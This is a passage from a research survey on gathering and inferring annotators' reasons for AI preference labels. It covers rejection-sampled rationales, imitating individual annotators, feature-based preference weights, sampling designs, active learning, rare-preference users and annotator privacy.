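Some researchers try to keep machine-written reasons out of their data. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared passages by AI and by expert writers and justified each choice in two or three sentences. The researchers ran the justifications through an AI detector and excluded anyone who had used a chatbot to write them, because they thought such reasons would undermine the preferences too. Inferred rationales are deliberately machine-written, and they don't mislead anybody as long as the dataset identifies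 them, but they still need to be useful.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, showed that they can be. They gave a language model a prompt, two answers and the known verdict, and asked it why the winner was better. They then trained models on both the verdict and the reason, using the identity

P(A over B, r) = P(A over B) × P(r | A over B),

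where r is the reason. The first factor rewards the model for favouring the winning answer, as ordinary training does. The second rewards it for being able to explain the verdict. On one dataset, 3,000 pairs with reasons worked about as well as 9,000 pairs without them.

The content of the reasons mattered. A model trained on shuffled reasons, each attached to the wrong pair of answers, lost 99% of its comparisons with a model trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed lost 87%. So the reasons have to fit the answers, but these results don't show that they have to reflect any particular person's thinking.

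The reasons that work best for this kind of training may be the wrong ones for modelling individuals. Models learned faster from general reasons, such as clarity or conciseness, than from detailed ones. The paper's theory favours reasons with a low H(R | Z), which is the uncertainty about the reason R once the verdict Z is known. A low value gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. But if H(R | Z) were zero, everyone who gave the same verdict would give the same reason, and Ana's reasons would add nothing to her labels.

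Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that wrote *Diverging Preferences*) use a method called rejection sampling, which keeps the human label hidden from the model:

1. A reasoning model receives an item and the instructions that the human annotators followed. It thinks step by step and gives a rating.
2. It does this 16 times, independently.
3. Software discards every account that ends in a different rating from the human one.
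4. The first remaining account becomes the inferred rationale. If none remains, the item goes unused.

The team applied this to eight rating tasks from five datasets and trained a small model on the resulting accounts. The table shows how well the model's ratings matched human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 when two sets of ratings put items in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

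| Task | Before training | Trained on labels | Trained on labels and inferred reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: complexity | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Stories: engagement | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Student essays | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| News summaries: consistency | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| News summaries: fluency | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Translations | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Chatbot answers: correctness | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
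| Chatbot answers: helpfulness | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Inferred reasons helped on every task except judging how engaging a story is, which is probably the most personal of the eight. Zhang and colleagues suspect that task had too little good data. The comparison with training on labels alone also somewhat favors the method. The starting model reasoned before answering, and training on bare labels taught it to skip that step, so some of the label-only model's disadvantage may come from no longer reasoning at all rather than from lacking the right reasons.

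The accounts were also useful without any training. The team had a model summarise them into clearer rating instructions, then gave the instructions to four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' average match with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.36. This is probably the easiest way to use the accounts for a developer who already has many unexplained labels.

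If a model's step-by-step reasoning is hidden, developers can show the model the human rating and ask for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues did this, then removed any mention of the rating from the explanation and had another model check that it still led to that rating. Instructions based on these explanations worked about as well on two of three tasks and less well on the third.

These experiments don't test whether the accounts resemble human thinking. Zhang and colleagues say that this was beyond the scope of their work, and that a matching rating makes a resemblance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. But in their conclusion they call the accounts "high-fidelity proxies" for human reasoning, which is a stronger claim than the experiments can support. Most of the ratings combined several people's scores, so there was no single person's reasoning to match. The team had also removed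 the items people disagreed on most from three of the datasets.

### Why the right label can come with the wrong reason

Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend that his business plan won't work. Ana prefers the first of two answers because its tone is kind. A model compares the same two answers eight times and favours the first in five attempts, citing its accuracy in three and its tone in two. All five pass the filter because they match Ana's label. If they are in random order and the first one is recorded as Ana's reason, there is a 60% chance that her record will cite accuracy, which was not her reason.

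Picking the most common reason would be worse, because that reason would be accuracy every time. Collecting even a thousand accounts wouldn't help either, because the split would still reflect how often the model generates each reason, not how Ana decided.

Ben, who chose the same answer for its accuracy, would get his reason from the same pool of accounts. An account that depends only on the item and the label can't contain any information about the person beyond the label. It can still help a model use the label better by describing features of the answers that might explain the label, which is probably why shared judges improve.

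The filter also works worst for people who disagree with the model. If the model has a probability p of giving Ana's rating on each attempt, the chance of at least one match in 16 is

1 − (1 − p)^16.

This is 81% when p is 0.1 but 28% when p is 0.02, so the judgments that make Ana most unusual are the most likely to drop out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle when the model and the human differ greatly. They suggest that future work infer accounts for each annotator separately, but that would make the problem worse, because individual ratings include the outliers that averaging hides.

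*In the Eye of the Beholder* provides the best evidence that a label doesn't determine a reason, even for one person. Its annotators judged a text and then a picture. In 391 pairs of judgments, they kept the same label and the researchers could classify their reasons. The reason changed in 157 of those pairs (40%). Two researchers independently sorted a sample of the pairs and agreed on 89% of them.

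These figures don't measure how often rejection sampling would fail. The picture often contained details that the text left out, so people had good grounds to give a new reason, and a model that saw the picture might have done the same. The study shows only that checking the label can't detect such a change. Even the best models in Wang and colleagues' study of rationale consistency missed most of the points that human annotators had made, which is a more direct warning about model-written reasons.

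### Can a model learn to explain as one person does?

A model might do better if it also had some of Ana's real explanations. She could explain some of her choices, and the model could write reasons for the rest in her style.

Sarumi and colleagues trained two such systems on about 1,500 explanations that four annotators wrote for language-inference items, nearly 380 each. They then compared the systems' explanations of 50 new items with what the annotators had written. On a scale where 100 means the same meaning, similarity averaged 51 for one system and 53 for the other. For the second system, similarity ranged from 46 for one annotator to 60 for another.

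These scores are hard to interpret because two explanations of the same item will have much in common whoever wrote them. A score of 53 would mean more if the researchers had also reported how closely each generated explanation matched the other three annotators' explanations. Some of the output was clearly not an imitation of any annotator. For example, one explanation ended by listing the probabilities of the three possible labels, which the system had copied from its prompt.

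Chen and colleagues tested imitation more strictly, on language inference and on a second task in which four annotators scored how closely two sentences matched in meaning. After ordinary training on one annotator's explanations, a second stage contrasts them with colleagues' explanations of the same or nearly the same verdicts. If the target is Ana and the colleague is Ben, this second stage minimises

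−log σ(β × [r(Ana's) − r(Ben's)]).

Here r is how much more probable the second stage has made an explanation, measured on a logarithmic scale. β controls the strength of the effect, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The training treats Ben's explanation as valid but less typical of Ana.

Another language model tested the result by comparing each generated verdict and explanation with the four human ones for the same item and picking the annotator whose response was most similar. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

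| What the imitating model had | Language inference | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A code for the annotator, with no examples | 24% | 24% |
| A written profile of the annotator | 24% | 36% |
| A profile and 50 examples in the prompt | 28% | 51% |
| Training on the annotator's explanations | 30% | 51% |
| The same, plus contrasts with colleagues | 33% | 56% |

The higher scores on sentence similarity may come partly from the verdicts. People rated the sentences on an 11-point scale, so the rating alone could often identify the annotator. On language inference, which had only three labels, the best method was just eight points better than guessing.

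The imitations were much easier to recognise in groups. Given groups of outputs from the best language-inference model, a classifier assigned the intended annotator an average probability of 87%. A model can therefore sound like Ana over many items and still give the wrong reason for any one of them. In a dataset meant to record why she made each choice, getting each reason right matters more than sounding like her overall.

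One pair of sentences from the study shows what the second stage can add. The first sentence called a man "a bad lot", and the second called him dishonest. The annotator had explained that bad people can be honest or dishonest. After ordinary training, the model wrote that the man could be dishonest but could also be a good person, which misses the annotator's point. After the second stage, it wrote that he was a bad lot but could be honest or dishonest. Two people who compared 50 sets of outputs also preferred the second stage's outputs overall.

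The method needs hundreds of explanations from each person. At the speed of PersonaJudge's annotators, 300 spoken explanations would take about 24 hours. The median annotator in Community Alignment wrote only about 29 short ones. The method also needed a separate set of trained weights for each annotator, because a single model that received only a code for each person failed to keep the annotators distinct. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle a new annotator with only a few examples.

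Stronger models may need fewer examples because prompting works better with them, but the larger models in the study weren't consistently better at imitating individuals. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with current frontier models or on preference judgments. The table also suggests that a profile is a poor substitute for examples, since adding 50 examples raised the sentence-similarity score from 36% to 51%.

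### What labels reveal without any reasons

Developers can also skip the explanations and use the labels to estimate what each person cares about. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this in three steps in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. First, they convert both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference with a few features. They use 32 features per dataset, of which about four apply to a typical pair. Second, a language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes that feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Third, they estimate how each feature affects people's choices, after accounting for length.

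For individuals, they fit the model

P(a prefers A to B) = σ(α + β_ja × z_j + γ × ℓ),

where z_j is how much more of feature j answer A has, ℓ is the difference in length, and α and γ are the same for everybody. The weight β_ja is specific to annotator a. The spread of these weights shows how much people differ over a feature.

In Community Alignment, people differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. The spread was 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but the model estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning a personal weight for this feature from up to 16 conversations improved predictions of the person's other choices by up to 1.1%, measured by AUC. When there were few conversations, choosing ones whose answers differed strongly in format helped.

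That is a small gain, but it comes from a single feature and needs no explanations. It can't be compared directly with the gains from reasons in PersonaJudge, which used different people and conversations and a different measure. The method also lets developers choose what to personalise. For example, they could adapt the format to each person without personalising political leanings.

Movva and colleagues then compared the features with reasons that annotators had written, which the method had not used. A language model judged that 60% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the features that applied to the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features that did not apply. The features therefore capture many of the things people mention. But a match shows only that the person mentioned one of about four differences between the answers, not that the method could have told which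 of them mattered to that person.

The method is also poorly suited to detecting whether annotators value correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, partly because the numbers they use to represent a text are unlikely to capture whether it is true. The method would therefore largely miss Ben's main criterion, while Ana's preference for complete answers might show up as a preference for detail or structure.

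Weights can also suggest the wrong reason. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. A developer who saw only the weight might conclude that the annotators didn't care about the environment, even though three-quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A single comment such as "I didn't ask about this" would have made the actual reason clear.

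Personal weights could still improve inferred rationales, because they contain information about Ana that a single label lacks. In the earlier example, the accounts favoured accuracy over tone by three to two. If Ana's other choices suggested that her odds of choosing for tone over accuracy were four times what the model assumed, the odds would become eight to three in favour of tone. Nobody seems to have tried this. The inferred reason would still be a guess based on her habits, so it would tend to be wrong when she judged differently from usual.

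## Which people and which items need a reason?

Models can't yet reliably fill in an annotator's missing reasons, but annotators may not have to explain every choice. A developer could collect labels from everyone and reasons for only some of the choices, using methods from survey statistics to sample those choices or methods from machine learning to pick the most informative ones. This approach works least well for annotators whose judgments are unlike anyone else's in the pool.

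### Reasons for a sample of choices

Two-phase sampling, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1938, collects inexpensive data from everyone and more expensive data from only a sample. Here, the first phase would collect labels. The developer would then sort the labels into groups, for example by whether the annotator agreed with the majority, and ask for reasons for a random sample from each group. The sampling rate can differ between groups, as long as the developer corrects for this afterwards.

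Suppose annotators agreed with the majority in 800 choices and dissented in 200, and the developer collects reasons for 100 choices of each kind. Annotators mention length in 20 of the majority reasons and 40 of the dissenting ones. Each majority reason represents eight choices and each dissenting reason represents two, so the estimated share of all choices for which annotators would mention length is (20 × 8 + 40 × 2) / 1,000, or 24%. The unweighted share, 60 of 200 or 30%, counts dissent too heavily.

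This works if every choice had a known chance of being selected and annotators answer when asked. If people who chose on a whim skip the question more often, the correction fails. The software should also record each label before showing whether it needs a reason, so that any effect of expecting to explain is similar for all choices.

The method gives good estimates for the whole pool and for large groups within it, but much rougher ones for individuals. If Ana mentions completeness in four of eight randomly chosen reasons, the true share across her 67 choices could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. The method also can't recover her reason for a choice she didn't explain.

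A split questionnaire gives different people different parts of a long survey. International school tests such as PISA use a version of this. For preference judgments, every annotator could label the same 24 pairs of answers, divided into six blocks of four, and explain their choices in two randomly assigned blocks. With 3,603 annotators, about 1,200 would explain their choice for each pair, and about 240 would explain their choices in any given combination of two blocks. Those 240 people's reasons would show whether people who cite completeness in one block also cite it in the other, which would be impossible to check if each annotator explained only one block.

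Statisticians usually fill the gaps with a model that predicts a person's missing answers from the ones they gave. This assumes that the model correctly describes how answers are related and that explaining one block of items doesn't change what people write about the next. The predicted reasons can be accurate enough for averages but wrong for an individual annotator. The design also needs annotators to respond to the same items, but in Community Alignment they wrote their own prompts after the first turn of each conversation.

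### Would eight reasons each be enough?

If Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators each gave eight spoken reasons, they would give 28,824 in total. At 292 seconds each, the reasons would take about 2,340 hours, about 88% less than explaining all 233,319 comparisons. The share of explained judgments, s in the cost formula, would fall from 1 to about 0.12. Each annotator would spend about 39 minutes giving reasons, and wages would cost roughly $65,000 to $210,000 in total.

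The saving on the whole project is smaller because the labels would still take about 3,700 hours. The total time for labels and reasons would fall by 73%. Training time wouldn't fall, and ten practice items per person would take longer than the eight reasons.

Eight is a plausible number because PersonaJudge's accuracy levelled off after four examples. Each of the model's two steps usually had its own examples, so "four examples" drew on six to eight different judgments, and "eight examples" on 12 to 16. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a trained model. Its accuracy was 60% with one past preference per person, 65% with two and 73% with either three or four. But those preferences came without reasons.

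The PersonaJudge result doesn't prove that eight reasons are enough, partly because the researchers had 40 explained judgments per person to draw from and balanced the examples by label. Eight random choices would often be less useful. If someone chooses neutral 10% of the time, for example, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight will be neutral. A developer can avoid this by collecting all the labels first and then selecting which ones the annotator should explain, but the annotator may have forgotten the decision by then. A reasonable compromise would be to select one choice for the annotator to explain after each batch of about eight.

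The figures that level off are also averages across four models and four kinds of example. In He and colleagues' results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on harmlessness with reasons included kept rising, from 46.0% with two examples to 49.4% with four and 53.7% with eight. Its accuracy on helpfulness changed little, at 56.8%, 55.7% and 55.8%. Some of this may be noise, but the rise suggests that some models and tasks could benefit from more than eight reasons.

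### Which choices to explain

Active learning is the practice of choosing which data to collect next based on what a model has already learned. The simplest rule is to ask about whatever the model is least sure of. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives the justification for comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers differ by Δ on one feature and the person has a probability p of choosing the first, the label's information about that feature's weight is

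p(1 − p) × Δ².

For the same Δ, a 50–50 comparison is nearly three times as informative as a 90–10 one.

But a prediction of 50% can mean either that the model has too little information about Ana or that Ana has no preference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates the two by taking the uncertainty of the model's average prediction and subtracting the average uncertainty that would remain if the person's criteria were known. The difference is large when competing theories about the person lead to different, confident predictions.

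Suppose a developer thinks Ana is equally likely to judge by completeness or by correctness. The table gives the chance that she picks the first answer under each theory. It also gives the score in bits, where 1 is the most the developer can learn from a choice between two answers.

| Pair of answers | If she judges by completeness | If she judges by correctness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete program with a bug, or correct single line | 95% | 5% | 0.71 |
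| Complete, working program, or single line that crashes | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Two nearly identical answers | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The rule would select the first pair for Ana to label, but the second pair may be the better one for her to explain. Her label on the second pair doesn't help determine which theory is right, but her reason could settle the matter if she can report it accurately. On the first pair, her label already mostly settles it. So a rule for choosing labels can exclude exactly the items where a reason would add most. Nobody seems to have tested a rule for choosing which existing labels to explain. Such a rule would select choices that several reasons fit equally well, and probably also choices that the model had predicted were unlikely.

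The available experiments test ways to choose which questions to ask people, not which explanations to request. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, trained a model on many people's answers to political surveys. For each new person, the method simulated how the answer to each of 20 possible questions would improve its predictions of the person's answers to five other questions, then asked the most useful one. They also tested the method on maths tests and a guessing game. It worked better than choosing questions at random, and the advantage was largest for answers that fewer than 30% of people gave. Planning several questions ahead improved the results further.

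A good question can reveal a rare preference that a random question would miss, which is encouraging for people with unusual views. But the model first had to learn from past respondents which answers tend to go together, and it would have little to learn from if hardly anyone in the pool shared a particular combination of views.

The best rule can also depend on how many questions a person will answer. *VISTA* (2026) allowed up to ten questions about people's values. On two of three datasets, its method improved predictions much faster than a standard adaptive test. On the third, the standard test was ahead after three questions, but VISTA had overtaken it by the tenth.

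The items Ana explains should also vary, since eight reasons about code would reveal little about how she judges poems. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) distinguishes asking about the criterion on which a model's estimate is least certain from asking about the one that reveals most about a person's other preferences. The second approach should help avoid reasons that repeat one another.

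Divisive items help show how people differ, but ordinary active learning handles them badly. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out that many methods assume each item has one true label. If a disagreement is real, more labels won't resolve it, and the method may keep requesting them. A developer interested in individuals would want reasons from people on both sides of the disagreement.

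### Which people to ask

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested rules for choosing annotators as well as items. Their most useful dataset has safety judgments on 990 chatbot conversations, with an average of 73 annotators per conversation. One rule picked the annotator who had most often given the rarest label. Another picked the one whose past conversations were least like the new one, and a third picked the one least like the other available annotators.

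Training with these rules took 30% to 38% fewer labels than training on the full dataset. Picking an annotator at random took 37% fewer, so most of the reduction came from not asking everybody. The researchers also measured how far the model's predictions were from the views of the worst-served tenth of annotators. This gap was 0.37 when they picked the least similar annotator and 0.45 when they picked at random, but picking the least similar annotator made predictions of the overall spread of opinion worse.

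Choosing annotators made little difference on two other datasets, which had only three or four annotators per item. The experiment also simulated annotation by selecting from labels people had already given, so nobody could refuse or get tired.

When a developer builds a system to choose which annotators to question, the goal matters more than the algorithm. The simulated system that Mortágua tested ranks annotators by their predicted performance. If a developer measured performance by agreement with the majority, such a system would send the fewest questions to the people whose reasons are hardest to guess.

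### Borrowing from similar people

A developer can also use other people's data to fill gaps in Ana's record. P-GenRM does this with preferences. From a few of a user's past choices, it writes a description of what the user seems to want and a set of scoring criteria, then scores new answers. It also sorts users into 50 groups and finds the most similar users within a person's group. The final score for an answer is

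(average of m scores based on the user's own history) + (average of n scores based on similar users' histories).

The table shows how often the smaller version of P-GenRM picked the answer the user had preferred. The data came from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and 720 people from PRISM.

| Scores combined | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the user's own history | 72.7% | 65.3% |
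| 16 from the user's own history | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 from the user's own history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from the user's own history and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 from the user's own history and 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding scores from eight similar users helped, but generating 16 more scores from the person's own history worked almost as well. Using 16 similar users removed the gain. The formula gives the two averages equal weight however many scores each contains, so the additional users were probably less similar. Using only similar users, without the person's own data, was no better than a single reward model trained on everybody's preferences, which scored 67.2% and 63.3%.

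P-GenRM borrowed choices, but nobody appears to have tested borrowing reasons in the same way. PersonaJudge's swapped examples included other people's reasons, but it averaged over all available annotators instead of looking for similar ones. Similar labels may also be a bad guide to whose reasons to borrow. Ana and Ben both chose the complete program, so they would seem to match, but borrowing Ben's reason would give Ana the wrong criterion. A developer could match people better after collecting a few reasons from each of them.

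### People with few neighbours

Suppose one annotator in 1,000 shares Ana's way of judging. In a pool of 3,603, only two or three others would judge as she does, so a system that borrowed from eight people would include at least five who judge differently.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) relies on other users' answers less visibly. It learns a few basic reward functions from many users and describes each new user by the weight they give each one. This needs few answers per person, but the weights can't express a taste that the basic functions leave out. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a theoretical study of recommender systems, shows how a taste could be left out. When a majority and a minority have entirely separate tastes, a system that compresses everyone's preferences with a small loss of accuracy can drop the minority's tastes while serving the majority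 perfectly.

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how large the difference can be by testing reward models on two datasets with constructed users, some with common preferences and some with rare ones. GPO and P-RLHF are existing methods for personalising a reward model.

| Method | Rare, dataset 1 | Common, dataset 1 | Rare, dataset 2 | Common, dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for everyone | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
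| GPO | 34% | 89% | 34% | 78% |
| P-RLHF | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |
| Further training on rare preferences only | 87% | 74% | 83% | 49% |

Personalisation alone didn't close the gap, and one method made it much worse on the first dataset. The last row shows that the rare preferences were learnable. PAFO trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one model to imitate the right specialist for each user. This improved predictions for people with rare preferences without collecting more data from them, so it makes sense to try better training before asking dissenters more questions.

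Real dissenters may be harder to learn about than constructed ones. PersonaJudge predicted real dissenters badly even though it used each person's own examples and never trained on the pool, so scarce data can't fully explain the difficulty. Real dissenters' judgments may be less consistent, or the language models may keep defaulting to conventional opinions.

On PRISM, P-GenRM's average accuracy was 65.2% when every group of users counted equally and 65.3% when every judgment did, so small groups did about as well as large ones. But the version without borrowing also scored 65.3% when every judgment counted equally. P-GenRM also assigns everyone to the nearest group, including people who don't fit well in any of them, and a group average can hide how accurate it is for those people.

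Asking every annotator for the same number of reasons can therefore leave the developer knowing less about some views than others. If Ben judges as hundreds of others do, his eight reasons add to thousands from people like him, while Ana's eight may be nearly all the developer has from people like her.

### Extra questions, burden and privacy

A developer could collect more reasons from people like Ana without increasing the total. If everyone gave six reasons, the 360 people who are hardest to predict could each give 20 more. Those 360, a tenth of the group, would spend just over two hours explaining their choices, while everyone else would spend 29 minutes.

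Asking for additional reasons could defeat its purpose if tired annotators gave worse ones or dissenters quit. Annotators should be able to refuse the extra work without losing other assignments, and hourly pay would at least compensate them for the time. The developer could also stop asking anyone whose new reasons no longer improve predictions of their other choices.

The developer shouldn't choose whom to ask solely by whose labels are hard to predict, because careless annotators are hard to predict too. Somebody who gives the same unusual verdict twice is a better candidate for further questions than somebody who changes it. Having an annotator label ten items again, without giving reasons, would take about ten minutes, roughly as long as two spoken reasons. The developer should also ask a few randomly chosen people with ordinary views the additional questions. Otherwise, annotators might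 notice that the questions go to people who disagree, and start giving more conventional answers.

These people's privacy is also harder to protect. A reason can reveal a religion, an illness or a family conflict that a label would not, and an unusual reason is easier to trace. If only three or four people in the pool share a view, the annotator's country may be enough to identify one of them. He et al. acknowledge that both reasons and telemetry raise privacy concerns, and call for transparency and consent. Their annotators could withdraw at any time, and the researchers promised to keep the recordings confidential.

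Annotators may not expect their reasons to be borrowed to model other people, and a model judging on Ben's behalf could repeat something personal that Ana wrote. Consent forms should therefore ask separately about using reasons to model the person who gave them, using them to model others, and publishing them. Deleting recordings after checking the transcripts would remove people's voices, and sharing only a coded criterion such as "wants a religious answer" would remove their wording, but a rare enough code can still identify someone. Leaving rare reasons out of a public release would protect the annotators who gave them, but outside researchers would see a more uniform pool than the real one. Letting vetted researchers work with the full set under supervision would avoid that, though fewer people could check the results.
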